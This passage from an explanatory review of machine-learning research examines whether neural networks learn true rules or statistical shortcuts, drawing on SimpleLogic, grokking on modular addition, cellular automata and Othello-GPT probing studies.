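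Zhang and colleagues call such a property a statistical feature. Other examples are the number of facts and the average number of adjectives per rule, which correlates with the answer because rules with many conditions rarely apply. The number of rules relates to the answer differently in labels-first problems, so a network that relies on that relationship will make mistakes when the sampling method changes.

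To test this explanation, the researchers removed the link between the number of rules in a problem and its answer. They generated ten times as many rules-first problems as they needed and kept a subset in which true and false were equally common at every number of rules up to 80. After training on this balanced set, BERT solved 68.1% of the labels-first problems at depth 6, up from 57.3%. Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson, who repeated the experiment two years later, found a smaller gain, from 50.0% to 57.2%.

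The original network, trained on unbalanced problems, fell from 95.5% accuracy on those to 88.3% on balanced ones, which suggests that it had been using the number of rules. Part of this drop occurred because the balanced problems were harder. Even the network trained on them scored lower on them (94.4%) than on unbalanced problems (97.0%).

Zhang and colleagues attribute the rest of the transfer gap to other statistical features, though they didn't remove those features to check. Removing them can quickly require generating many more problems. If a share p of the problems with some property is true, we balance them by keeping only as many true problems as there are false ones. This leaves a share of 2(1 − p), so we have to generate 1/(2(1 − p)) times as many problems.

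| Property of the problem | Share with the answer "true" | Problems to generate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 times as many |
| 15 facts, 2.65–2.75 adjectives per rule | 97.5% | 20 times as many |
| 15 facts, 2.65–2.75 adjectives per rule, 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 times as many |

These are minimum figures, because other combinations of the three properties can be even more lopsided. They make it implausible that anyone could remove every such correlation from randomly generated logic problems. A network might still learn the rules from these problems, because forward chaining brings the loss to zero and counting rules and facts never does.

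### Why covering every problem is not enough

No amount of data can separate the two three-bit mechanisms. In SimpleLogic, however, rules-first sampling gives every problem some probability, so only forward chaining reaches the lowest possible expected log loss. BERT did not learn this solution either because it had too few examples or because of how gradient training works.

György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) show in *Beyond Statistical Learning* how much the number of examples can matter. Suppose a learner compares two 30-bit numbers, and the rule that labels each pair is either "the left number is larger" or "the left number is at least as large". These rules disagree only when the numbers are equal, which happens about once in a billion random pairs. After a million random pairs, the learner almost certainly can't know which rule produced the labels, and either rule would score practically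 100% on a random test.

A teacher who knows the rule can do far better by choosing the examples. György and colleagues prove that at most 122 well-chosen pairs are enough to teach the rule to a learner that places the boundary between the two answers as far as possible from the nearest examples. So the obstacle is that random sampling hardly ever produces the pairs that matter, though it could produce any of them.

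György and colleagues cite a result by Guy Van den Broeck, one of the researchers behind SimpleLogic, showing that a transformer whose weights solve a logic task exactly can stop doing so after further training on examples of the same task. They therefore want researchers to aim for exact learning, which requires the right answer on every possible input rather than good performance on average.

### Writing out the proof

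Zhang and colleagues tested one network, small by current standards, which had to answer true or false after a single pass through its layers. They say their conclusion extends naturally to other neural networks, but their experiment doesn't show how well a network would do if it were much larger, were trained on much more data, or could write down intermediate results.

Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson (2024) reproduced the failure with BERT in *Reasoning in Transformers*, then trained BART, a model of similar size that generates text, to write a whole proof ending in the answer. In another version, BART named only the next rule to apply, and a conventional program applied it and updated the list of facts. György and colleagues trained a 10-layer transformer from scratch on problems with every step of forward chaining written out. All the networks in the table were trained on rules-first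 problems. The scores are for depth 6, except in the last row, which covers all depths up to 6.

| Network and output | Rules-first test | Labels-first test |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, answer only (Zhang and colleagues) | 95.5% | 57.3% |
| BERT, answer only (Enström and colleagues) | 95.9% | 50.0% |
| BART, whole proof (Enström and colleagues) | 78.1% | 63.4% |
| BART, one rule at a time, with a program (Enström and colleagues) | 99.97% | 100% |
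| 10-layer transformer, forward chaining written out (György and colleagues) | 100% | 99.9% |

Both successful methods keep an up-to-date list of known facts where the network can read it. In one, the program rewrites the list, and in the other, the network rewrites it after each step. Each prediction then needs only one step of logic, which BERT could already manage. The number of rules in a problem also does little to help predict which rule comes next. Having BART write whole proofs did little on its own to remove the shortcuts.

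Both methods make some mistakes. The transformer with written steps made about two mistakes on 2,048 labels-first problems. Those problems were smaller than the original ones, with at most 20 adjectives and 40 rules. In up to 0.87% of proofs, BART named a rule that wasn't in the problem. In one case it wrote "courageous" where the rule had "fearless", presumably because it had earlier been trained on ordinary text, where the two words mean much the same.

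Studies of later language models suggest the same. In *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), models fine-tuned on written logical steps did well on problems outside the training distribution that required long chains of reasoning. Models may not need to be shown the steps. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) proves that a transformer can learn to move along a chain one step at a time when rewarded only for the final answer, provided that the training problems include a fixed share of easy ones.

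*Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) examined how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available language model, computes deductions as it writes them out. Attention heads in the middle layers matched the conditions of rules, and a few heads accounted for most of the effect on which rule the model chose. This resembles a step of forward chaining, though such heads could still fail on unusual problems.

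### Longer calculations

These tests of written steps on SimpleLogic changed the sampling method but not the depth of the problems. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) changed the size of the problems, using multiplication, logic grid puzzles, and the task of picking numbers from a list to get the largest sum without picking two neighbours. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication questions. It was almost always right on new questions of the sizes it had trained on, but its accuracy fell sharply on larger ones.

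Writing out the steps didn't help this time. GPT-3 again did almost perfectly on problems of familiar sizes and failed on larger ones. Training long after accuracy had levelled off didn't help either, and two such runs cost $90,000.

Dziri and colleagues looked for shortcuts by measuring how much some of the input reveals about each part of the answer. They divide the reduction in entropy by the original entropy:

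relative information gain = [H(output) − H(output given the chosen inputs)] / H(output)

"Faith and Fate" (Dziri et al., 2023) uses relative information gain to predict which patterns transformers will learn. This measures how much knowing some of the inputs reduces uncertainty about an output, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). For y = a XOR b, with random bits, the gain is 0 if we know only a, and 1 if we know both bits. In multiplication, the last digits of the two factors determine the last digit of the product, so the gain is 1. The first digits of the factors only correlate with the first digit of the product (10 × 10 is 100, but 19 × 19 is 361). The models learned both patterns, which let them get parts of an answer right without working through the whole calculation. Such shortcuts are not necessarily mistakes, since the last-digit pattern is a correct rule of arithmetic.

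The models were also more likely to be right when the partial calculations for a question had appeared often in training. Dziri and colleagues interpret this as pattern matching, though frequent partial calculations may just be easier. The models' written steps provide more direct evidence. When one model multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size absent from its training, 82.3% of its correct answers came with at least one error in the written steps, so those steps can't have been the full basis for the answers.

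Dziri and colleagues also argue that errors must accumulate in long calculations. Let ε be the probability of a mistake at each step, and c the probability that a step turns a wrong result back into the right one. The probability s(n) of being right after n steps is then

s(n) = (1 − ε) × s(n − 1) + c × (1 − s(n − 1))

which approaches c/(c + ε). If ε is 1% and c is 0.1%, the model is right 39% of the time after 100 steps and about 9% of the time in the long run. They assume that c is tiny because a wrong intermediate result rarely leads to the right one by luck. But a model that checked its work and corrected half of its errors at the next step would have a c of 50%, and its accuracy would level off at 98%. The argument therefore has little force against models that can find their own mistakes, and Dziri and colleagues themselves recommend methods that let a model revise its output.

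### The right logic with the wrong inputs

One way to avoid statistical shortcuts is to build the logic into the system, but the system can still reach correct answers from misread inputs. In a neurosymbolic system, for example, a network might read two pictures of handwritten bits and pass its readings to a fixed XOR rule. Suppose that training scores only the final answer, and that the network reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. The XOR is still correct, because inverting both bits doesn't change whether they differ.

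| Bits in the pictures | Network's reading | XOR of the reading | AND of the reading | Correct AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 11 | 0 (correct) | 1 | 0 |
| 01 | 10 | 1 (correct) | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 01 | 1 (correct) | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 00 | 0 (correct) | 0 | 1 |

This network can reach zero loss and stay perfectly accurate on new pictures, however we sample them. Changing the sampler exposed BERT's reliance on the number of rules, but it would not expose the fault here. That fault appears only when someone inspects the readings or uses them for another purpose. For example, if we replace XOR with AND (the last two columns), the system is wrong whenever the bits are equal.

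In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) use the term "reasoning shortcut" for cases where a system reaches high accuracy using concepts that don't mean what its designers intended. They find these shortcuts difficult to deal with, which they say casts doubt on how trustworthy and interpretable existing neurosymbolic systems are.

More XOR examples can't remove the inverted reading, because it has the same loss as the correct one. Marconato and Teso (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, link such shortcuts to the optima of the loss and discuss the limits of two remedies. The first, requiring the readings to contain enough information to reconstruct the input, would not help with XOR, since an inverted bit is as informative as a correct one. The second is to label some of the concepts directly. If the network treats all pictures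 of the same digit alike, one picture labelled 0 is enough to rule out the inversion.

An additional task can also rule out the inverted reading. Suppose the system must also compute the parity of three pictures. Inverting three bits changes the number of 1s from k to 3 − k, which turns odd into even or the reverse, so the inverted reading always gives the wrong parity. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries of this kind and gives an example in which two digits can swap places without violating any of the addition rules the system must satisfy. Two bits are few enough to check every possible reading by hand. For larger systems, *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), an introduction to the subject, covers methods for diagnosing shortcuts and an impossibility result about bounding the risk that a system has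 learned one.

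## Can a network learn a rule that its examples never show?

For inputs that never occur in training, a network's answer depends on its inductive bias, unless other examples constrain it indirectly.

### The simplest polynomial that fits

In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023), Abbe, Bengio and colleagues trained networks on every input in one part of the input space and none from the rest. They write bits as +1 and −1. If +1 stands for 0 and −1 for 1, XOR becomes multiplication, because the product of two bits is −1 exactly when they differ. Any function of such bits is a weighted sum of products of bits, and the degree of a product is the number of bits in it.

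Suppose the target is x₁x₂, but x₁ is +1 in every training example. The functions x₁x₂ and x₂ then agree on all the training data. Abbe and colleagues found that networks tend to learn x₂, which has the lower degree. Such a network is wrong on every input where x₁ is −1, because the correct answer there is −x₂.

They call the preferred solution the min-degree interpolator. Among all functions that fit the training data, it puts as little weight as possible on the products of highest degree, then on those of the next degree, and so on. For XOR with the pair (−1, −1) missing, this function is x₁ + x₂ − 1:

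| x₁ | x₂ | XOR (x₁x₂) | x₁ + x₂ − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 (never shown) | +1 | −3 |

In this encoding, the negative answer in the last row matches OR. A learner with equal priors on XOR and OR should give the two possible answers for the missing pair equal probability, but these networks strongly favor OR's answer. A transformer that received 15 bits, 13 of them irrelevant, learned a function very close to x₁ + x₂ − 1. It can output −3 because it was trained on squared error, not log loss.

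Abbe and colleagues prove that the bias exists in some simple models, including networks with many input bits in which only the last layer is trained. Their evidence for transformers is experimental.

The bias also helps explain why networks trained on short problems fail on longer ones. Suppose a network learns the parity of three bits from examples with at most one −1. The function x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2 fits all of these examples, but on an input with two −1s it gives −3 instead of +1. The bias can also speed up learning if the examples arrive in a suitable order. A network that couldn't learn the parity of 30 bits from 100,000 ordinary examples succeeded when training began with strings containing few −1s and gradually added the others.

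Some networks don't follow the bias. Abbe and colleagues repeated the frozen-bit experiment with transformers that had no position codes and in which each position could attend only to itself and earlier positions. With the two relevant bits at the start of the input and the first of them frozen, the average learned function was 0.45x₂ + 0.55x₁x₂. When x₁ is −1, this gives −0.10x₂, which has the correct sign but is close to zero. Most other placements of the bits produced functions close to the simple solution, and adding position codes largely restored the bias. Transformers also nearly recovered a four-bit parity with one bit frozen when the input contained no irrelevant bits.

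These exceptions don't show that such networks are better at finding the true rule, because the same answers would be wrong if the true rule were the simpler function.

### A hidden entry with visible consequences

*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) tests a case where the data do contain indirect evidence about the missing entry. The data come from a cellular automaton, a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that change in steps. A fixed table with eight entries determines a cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. In the automaton called Rule 150, the next value is the XOR of these three values.

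Gray trained a two-layer transformer on rows of 101 cells to predict the next four steps, using each prediction as the input for the next. Gray hid one of the rule's eight entries by leaving it out of the loss. To hide the entry for 111, for example, the loss ignored the prediction for the middle cell wherever three neighbouring cells were 111, at every step. The pattern 111 therefore appeared in the network's inputs, but the network never received the correct output for it.

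An error on the hidden entry still causes errors elsewhere one step later:

| | Correct entry (111 gives 1) | Wrong entry (111 gives 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting row | 0011100 | 0011100 |
| After one step | 0101010 | 0100010 |
| Middle three cells after two steps | 010 | 101 |

The loss excludes the middle cell after one step. But it includes the three cells in the last line, because their correct values come from the patterns 101, 010 and 101, whose entries are visible. The wrong entry for 111 makes all three predictions wrong.

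To check that the data contain enough information, Gray treated the hidden cells as unknowns in a system of equations. The equations from one step determine none of the hidden cells, but two steps give about 31 equations for 12 or 13 unknowns per row, which is enough to determine them all.

### Why similar examples give the wrong answer

Some critics say that neural networks only interpolate, meaning they predict from the most similar training examples. Gray chose XOR because this strategy always fails on it. Flipping any one bit changes the XOR, so the three patterns that differ from 111 in a single bit all have the opposite label.

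| Distance from 111 | Patterns | XOR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 011, 101, 110 | 0 |
| 2 bits | 001, 010, 100 | 1 |
| 3 bits | 000 | 0 |

The correct label for 111 is 1. A vote among the nearest one, three, five or seven patterns gives 0 every time. A kernel predictor lets every example vote but gives closer ones more weight. If the weight is r^d for an example at distance d, with r between 0 and 1, the votes for the correct label minus those against it come to

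−3r + 3r² − r³ = (1 − r)³ − 1

which is negative for every such r. Gray proves similar results for kernel regression and decision trees.

These proofs cover predictors that are given only the seven visible patterns and their labels. Gray also gave a random forest (a collection of decision trees) the whole starting row and the labels from all four steps. With 500 trees, it predicted less than 1% of the hidden cells correctly in the two cases tested. But the forest predicted each cell directly from the starting row and did not feed its own predictions back in, which is the step that exposes a wrong entry.

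The comparison shows that similarity between patterns is not enough for the task, but it doesn't show that the task needs a transformer. On a related rule, a convolutional network, which applies the same small formula at every position, did slightly better than Gray's transformer.

### How often the network found the hidden entry

Gray counted a run as successful if the network was right on at least 70% of the hidden cells. Gray did ten runs for each of the eight patterns, and 8 of the 80 runs succeeded within 50 epochs (passes through the training data), all on the same two patterns. Gray then trained networks on the other six patterns for 220 epochs, and 47 of 60 runs succeeded. All ten runs succeeded on four of those patterns, but only three and four runs succeeded on the other two. The best networks were right on every hidden cell.

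The 47 of 60 result shows that many of the early failures were due to short training. It is not an overall success rate, because it leaves out the two patterns that had partly worked before.

Another rule, which Gray calls Rule D, uses five cells at a time and has 32 table entries, of which Gray hid eight. The networks differed in what they passed from one step to the next:

| Input to the next step | Accuracy on hidden entries | Successful runs |
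|---|---|---|
| Predicted probabilities | 96.7% | 10 of 10 |
| Predictions rounded to 0 or 1 | 65.5% | 1 of 10 |
| None (one-step prediction only) | 63.1% | 0 of 10 |

A constant guess would score 62.5%, so one-step training taught the network almost nothing about the hidden entries. The proofs about similarity don't apply to Rule D, whose output doesn't change with every bit. These results therefore provide evidence about the training method but little about interpolation.

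Learning also depended on how much of the table was visible. With 14 of the 32 entries hidden, accuracy was still 99.8%, but with 16 hidden, no run succeeded. For a different five-cell rule, accuracy was 97.1% with 24 entries hidden.

### How probabilities teach a strict rule

Suppose a hidden cell should be 1 and the network gives this a probability of 0.4. If it rounds 0.4 to 0 before the next step, several later predictions will be wrong. Raising 0.4 to 0.41 would still give 0 after rounding, so the loss has no slope for training to follow. If the network passes on 0.4 itself, the same small increase slightly improves the later predictions, so training can keep raising the probability until it is close to 1.

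For XOR, we can calculate how much of the signal gets through. If three cells are independently 1 with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the probability P that their XOR is 1 satisfies

1 − 2P = (1 − 2p₁)(1 − 2p₂)(1 − 2p₃)

A small change in p₁ therefore changes P by (1 − 2p₂)(1 − 2p₃) times as much. If the network is certain of the other two cells, P changes by as much as p₁ does. If it gives each of them a probability of 0.85, P changes by 49% as much, and at 0.6 by only 4%. A trained network need not combine probabilities exactly this way, but the calculation fits what Gray observed. Accuracy on the hidden entry of Rule 150 stayed near zero until accuracy on the visible entries passed about 85%, and then it rose sharply.

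The network thus passes through intermediate probabilities on its way to a strict rule. Rounding makes learning much less reliable but doesn't always prevent it, because training can use an artificial slope for the rounding step. On Rule 30, another three-cell rule, training with rounding succeeded in 10 of 60 runs with patterns on which a vote of the nearest three examples would be wrong.

### What two of the networks computed

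Gray examined the internal activations of two networks that had learned Rule 150 perfectly. After the first layer, probes recovered each neighbour's value with about 75% accuracy, but the XOR with only 57%. After the second layer, their accuracy on the XOR was 98%. This suggests that the first layer gathers the inputs and the second combines them. Disabling the second layer reduced accuracy on the hidden entry to zero.

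Gray also fitted a polynomial to each network's outputs and reports zero error. The zero error adds little, since a polynomial with eight coefficients can match any table of eight entries. The polynomials' large interaction terms confirm that the networks compute something like XOR, but the networks' perfect accuracy had already shown that.

A separate proof shows that a single transformer block can compute any three-cell rule exactly. Two attention heads fetch the neighbours' values, and eight units each detect one of the eight patterns. The proof doesn't show that training finds suitable parameters.

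### New combinations of familiar operators

Gray's other benchmark uses whole numbers from 0 to 63 and seven operators that act on their binary digits, including XOR, OR and shifts by one place. The network receives five numbers a, b, c, d and u. The first four satisfy

(a op₁ b) op₂ c = d

for two unknown operators. The network has to name both, give the result of a op₁ b, and then apply op₂ to that result and u. For example, 12, 10, 1 and 7 fit XOR followed by OR, because 12 XOR 10 is 6, and 6 OR 1 is 7. If u is 8, the final answer is 6 OR 8, which is 14.

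Gray trained networks on 48 of the 49 ordered pairs of operators and tested them on the remaining one, repeating this for every pair. Accuracy on the missing pair averaged 41.8% and ranged from 9.2% to 73.2%. Nearest-neighbour prediction and a simple network scored zero on every pair, and kernel regression averaged 4.3%. In the four cases where Gray trained networks to output only the operators' names, without the intermediate results, accuracy fell by between two fifths and four fifths.

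The network never saw the missing pair, but it saw both operators in other pairs, so this tests whether it can recombine them. The most informative comparison is with a program that worked out each operator's table from the training examples and then tried every pair. In the seven cases Gray reports, the program scored between 99% and 100%, so the training data contained nearly everything needed, and the transformers used only part of it.

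In a further test, Gray changed c and d to fit a different second operator. The network then predicted the new operator in 77–100% of cases and usually kept its prediction for the first. This is good evidence that it had learned which inputs determine which operator, at least for the one pair tested.

### How much this settles

The results are compatible because Abbe and colleagues removed all information about the missing cases, whereas Gray removed only the labels and left the consequences in the data. A network can learn an entry it never sees if a wrong answer there makes visible predictions worse and training can trace the error back to its source. If nothing in the data depends on the entry, only the network's bias determines its answer.

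Gray argues that the result refutes the claim that transformers can't, even in principle, go beyond interpolation. It does if interpolation means comparing labelled patterns by similarity, as Gray defines it. But the result depended heavily on the training set-up, which forced the network to apply one rule repeatedly to its own outputs. Ordinary language model training feeds the model the real previous words, not its own probabilities, so it doesn't automatically provide the same signal. Gray accepts that the experiments don't show whether large language models learn rules in this way.

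The evidence also comes from a single author, who trained tiny networks on artificial data without noise. Nobody appears to have published a reply or an independent replication yet.

A network can also handle an entirely new rule if its input contains examples of that rule. In *Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers*, Burtsev (2024) trained transformers on sequences from many randomly chosen automata. They learned to predict the next state under different rules, but their accuracy fell sharply when they had to predict several steps ahead.

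### Memorising first, generalising later

In the experiments so far, the missing cases shared a pattern. When they are instead scattered at random through a table, a network may first memorise the examples and learn the rule much later. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported this delay in *Grokking* and named it grokking.

"Grokking: Generalization Beyond Overfitting on Small Algorithmic Datasets" describes small transformers trained on operations such as addition and division modulo 97, in which results wrap around after 96 as hours do on a clock. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the network had to learn how the symbols were related from the examples alone. A network trained on half of the division table was almost perfect on those examples in under 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half showed little improvement until step 100,000 and approached 100% only after nearly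 a million steps.

The late improvement doesn't always happen. Power and colleagues found that a network learning the operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 did not generalise within their training budget, even when it was trained on 95% of the table.

### Addition as rotation

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) shows how one such network computes its answers. The network was a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113, with 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs as examples.

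The network turns each number into a rotation. For a whole number k, let w = 2πk/113, so that a corresponds to the angle wa. Adding 113 to a number turns the angle through k full circles, which changes nothing, so the wrap-around takes care of itself. The first layer of parameters turns a and b into the sines and cosines of their angles. The network then combines them according to the identities

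cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, it gives each possible answer c a score based on

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

This is 1 when c is the correct sum and less than 1 for every other answer.

With only one value of k, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the correct one. When k = 14, for example, the correct answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the answer that is off by 8 scores only 1.40.

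Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network. Removing any of the five frequencies from its output increased the loss substantially. Removing all the other frequencies reduced the loss by 70%, so the part of the output that the account leaves out was mostly noise. When they removed the ten directions in the activations that carry the five sines and five cosines, the loss rose to 5.27 nats, which is worse than the 4.73 nats from guessing uniformly among the 113 answers.

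This is much stronger evidence about a network's internal computation than a test score or a successful probe. But the network learned modular addition by a different method from the ordinary one, which adds two numbers and subtracts 113 if the sum is 113 or more. If learning the mechanism means having internal parts that match those of the process behind the data, even this network has not learned it.

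### What happens during the delay

Because they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could follow its development during training. They measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies and without them.

| Epochs | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | The network memorised its training examples without using the five frequencies |
| 1,400–9,400 | The rotation algorithm gradually formed, while accuracy on new pairs stayed low |
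| 9,400–14,000 | The memorised solution disappeared, and accuracy on new pairs rose suddenly |

The network had therefore learned most of the algorithm before its accuracy suddenly rose. Until then, what remained of the memorised solution interfered with its answers.

Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, a common training technique that continually shrinks the parameters. Both solutions fit the training examples, but the rotation algorithm does so with smaller parameters, so weight decay favours it. Their networks never generalised without weight decay or some other method of discouraging complicated solutions. But weight decay can't be necessary in every case, since Power and colleagues' million-step run generalised without it.

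### What later work changed

Later studies showed that the delay is not a reliable sign of learning a rule. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced it with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on the kind of arithmetic tasks where researchers first saw it. They trace it to a mismatch in how training loss and test loss depend on the overall size of the parameters. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found the delay even in linear regression. By contrast, *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) reports that networks with fixed random features don't show the delay on modular tasks, and connects it there with learning the right features.

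Networks can learn algorithms other than rotation. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes work by Zhong and others, who named the rotation algorithm the "clock" and discovered an alternative they called the "pizza". Both arrange the numbers in circles but combine them differently. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024), one network can run several algorithms in parallel. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clock and pizza networks both implement approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders under several divisors. If so, the networks share a more abstract method, though they differ in detail.

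Researchers still disagree about why training finds these solutions. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) largely supports the earlier account, in which the network memorises first and weight decay then removes what remains of the memorised solution. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) argues that a network's ability to represent addition with sines and cosines doesn't explain why it learns to do so in training. Earlier theories often assumed sines and cosines from the start, so this study looks for statistics of the training examples that push the parameters towards particular frequencies.

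## Do networks represent the hidden state of the process behind their data?

In modular addition, the two numbers a network receives determine the answer. In many other processes, what can happen next depends on a hidden state that does not appear directly in the data. For example, the record of a board game lists the moves but not the positions, and the position determines which moves are legal. A network that predicts such records well may have reconstructed the position, or it may rely on correlations between moves. To find out which, researchers examine its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output.

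### Reading activations and changing them

To train a probe, researchers run the network on many inputs, save the activations of one layer and label each set of activations with the property they are looking for, such as the contents of a square. They then fit a small classifier to predict the label from the activations and test it on new inputs. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer and picks the answer with the largest sum. A nonlinear probe has an extra layer, so it can do some calculation of its own.

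A probe can succeed even if the network doesn't use the quantity being probed. Suppose a network receives the bits a and b but only has to output a. Its activations may still carry b, so a probe could read b perfectly, although b has no effect on the output. A nonlinear probe could even compute a XOR b from the two bits when the network never did. A linear probe can't compute XOR from a and b alone, so if one gave the right answer for all four combinations of bits, that would be better evidence that the network had computed the XOR.

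The score also needs something to compare it with. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a floor, which is the best score possible from some simple part of the input, and a ceiling, which is the best score possible from the whole input. What matters is how much of the gap between them, the headroom, the probe recovers:

(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In one of Garg's tests, a probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 when the data changed, because the new data contained less information about the quantity, not because the network failed. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so the probe recovered 82% of the range between them, up from 78%.

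To test whether the network uses a quantity, researchers change its activations partway through a calculation so that the probe gives a different value. They then let the calculation continue and check whether the output changes as it should for the new value.

### A board recovered from moves alone

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. Because a disc can change colour many times, the list of moves doesn't directly show who owns a square.

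Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received each move as one of 60 arbitrary tokens, with no information about which squares were neighbours. After training, its top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, down from 93.29% before. The researchers also trained a network without the games that began with one opening move, a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was 0.02%, so memorised games can't explain the result.

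Nonlinear probes recovered the board well, misclassifying only 1.7% of squares at the best layer, compared with about 25% on an untrained network. The error rates of linear probes never fell below 20%.

Li and colleagues then picked a square on the board, adjusted the activations until the probe decoded a different disc there, and repeated this at each following layer. Editing a single layer was unlikely to work, because later layers also draw on activations the edit hasn't changed. In one example, the layer after the first edit restored the original disc.

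The test compared the N legal moves on the changed board with the network's N most probable moves. Each illegal move on the network's list counted as an error, and so did each legal move missing from it. Across 1,000 test cases, the edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. Since the lists are the same length, each illegal move on the network's list displaces a legal one and counts as two errors, so 0.12 errors means 0.06 wrong moves per case.

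In another 1,000 cases, which used boards that can't arise in any legal game, the edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.59 to 0.06. This is the study's most impressive result, because the network can't have learned from its training games which moves usually follow such positions.

### "Mine" and "yours"

Whether the linear probes worked turned out to depend on the labels. Li and colleagues had labelled each square black, white or empty. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). With these labels, a linear probe classified about 99.6% of squares correctly at the best layer, compared with 75% for black and white.

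The difference arises because a disc's colour is the XOR of two statements. The disc is black if exactly one of them is true: it belongs to the player about to move, or it is White's turn. The network's activations encode whether each statement is true in a simple form, but a linear probe can't combine the two into a colour. The earlier nonlinear probe could because it had an extra layer, so part of the computation happened in the probe itself. Garg's comparison fits this explanation. The locations where the players have placed discs are enough to account for the linear black-and-white probe's score, while the probe for "mine" and "theirs" recovers 92% of the headroom.

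The new labels also made the edits much simpler. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the current player's, Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of one fixed list of numbers, the "mine" direction, to the activations instead of adjusting them step by step. This left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without an edit. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc left an average of 0.02 errors.

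Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. This would not happen if the network always computed the board first and then used it to choose moves. Late in the game most squares are full, so simpler clues may be enough to identify the legal moves. Editing the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions in these late positions, leaving an average of only 0.112 errors. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network contains several circuits for the same task, only some of which use the board representation.

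### A patchwork of local rules

These experiments show that the activations represent the board, but they don't show how the network computes it. Lin and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, found that the network uses many separate rules, each tied to particular squares. A programmer would write one rule for trapping discs and apply it in all eight directions from any square. One of the network's rules shifts its representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs" if a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. This rule is sometimes wrong because it doesn't depend on who owned the discs on B4 and C4, but later layers usually correct the error.

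Whether a move is legal also depends on local patterns of discs, and according to Lin and colleagues, 1,036 such patterns can make a move legal. Individual neurons in three of the later layers detected 75.2% of these patterns almost perfectly. Other neurons responded mainly to the number of moves played, which helps because corners and edges become available only later in the game.

Lin and colleagues called the patchwork their "best guess" in an interim report, and they couldn't rule out that the network also contains a single compact algorithm. Readers commented that a patchwork may be close to the best a transformer of this size can do. The obvious algorithm updates the board after every move, which can take 60 steps in sequence, but the network has only eight layers. The network also can't work out the current board from the finished board of the previous move, because that board appears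 only in later layers. One reader added that a compiled program for checking legal moves would also look like a long series of local checks to someone who had never seen its source code.

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested the local rules more systematically. They tried to predict each neuron's activity from the board with a decision tree, a sequence of at most four yes-or-no questions. The trees worked well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer. Replacing such neurons with their trees hardly affected the network's accuracy, while deleting the neurons reduced it sharply.

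Their more detailed test gave a weaker result. They switched off the neurons that should recognise one pattern, then looked at positions where only this pattern made a certain move legal. For squares outside the centre, the move's probability fell by 0.062 on average, compared with 0.031 where a different pattern made the same move legal. It fell below 1% of its original value in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.76% where a different pattern made the move legal. The neurons matter for the patterns their trees describe, but other parts of the network must also recognise them. Singh and colleagues also cite work by Maar (2025) on disc-flipping circuits that don't follow rules of this kind.

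Othello-GPT represents the state of the game in a form that researchers can read and edit, but nobody has found in the network a compact version of the rule that takes the game from one state to the next. There is therefore good evidence both for the claim that the network "learned Othello", which is mostly about the state, and for the claim that it learned a collection of tricks, which is mostly about the rule.

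### The Othello results in 2025 and 2026

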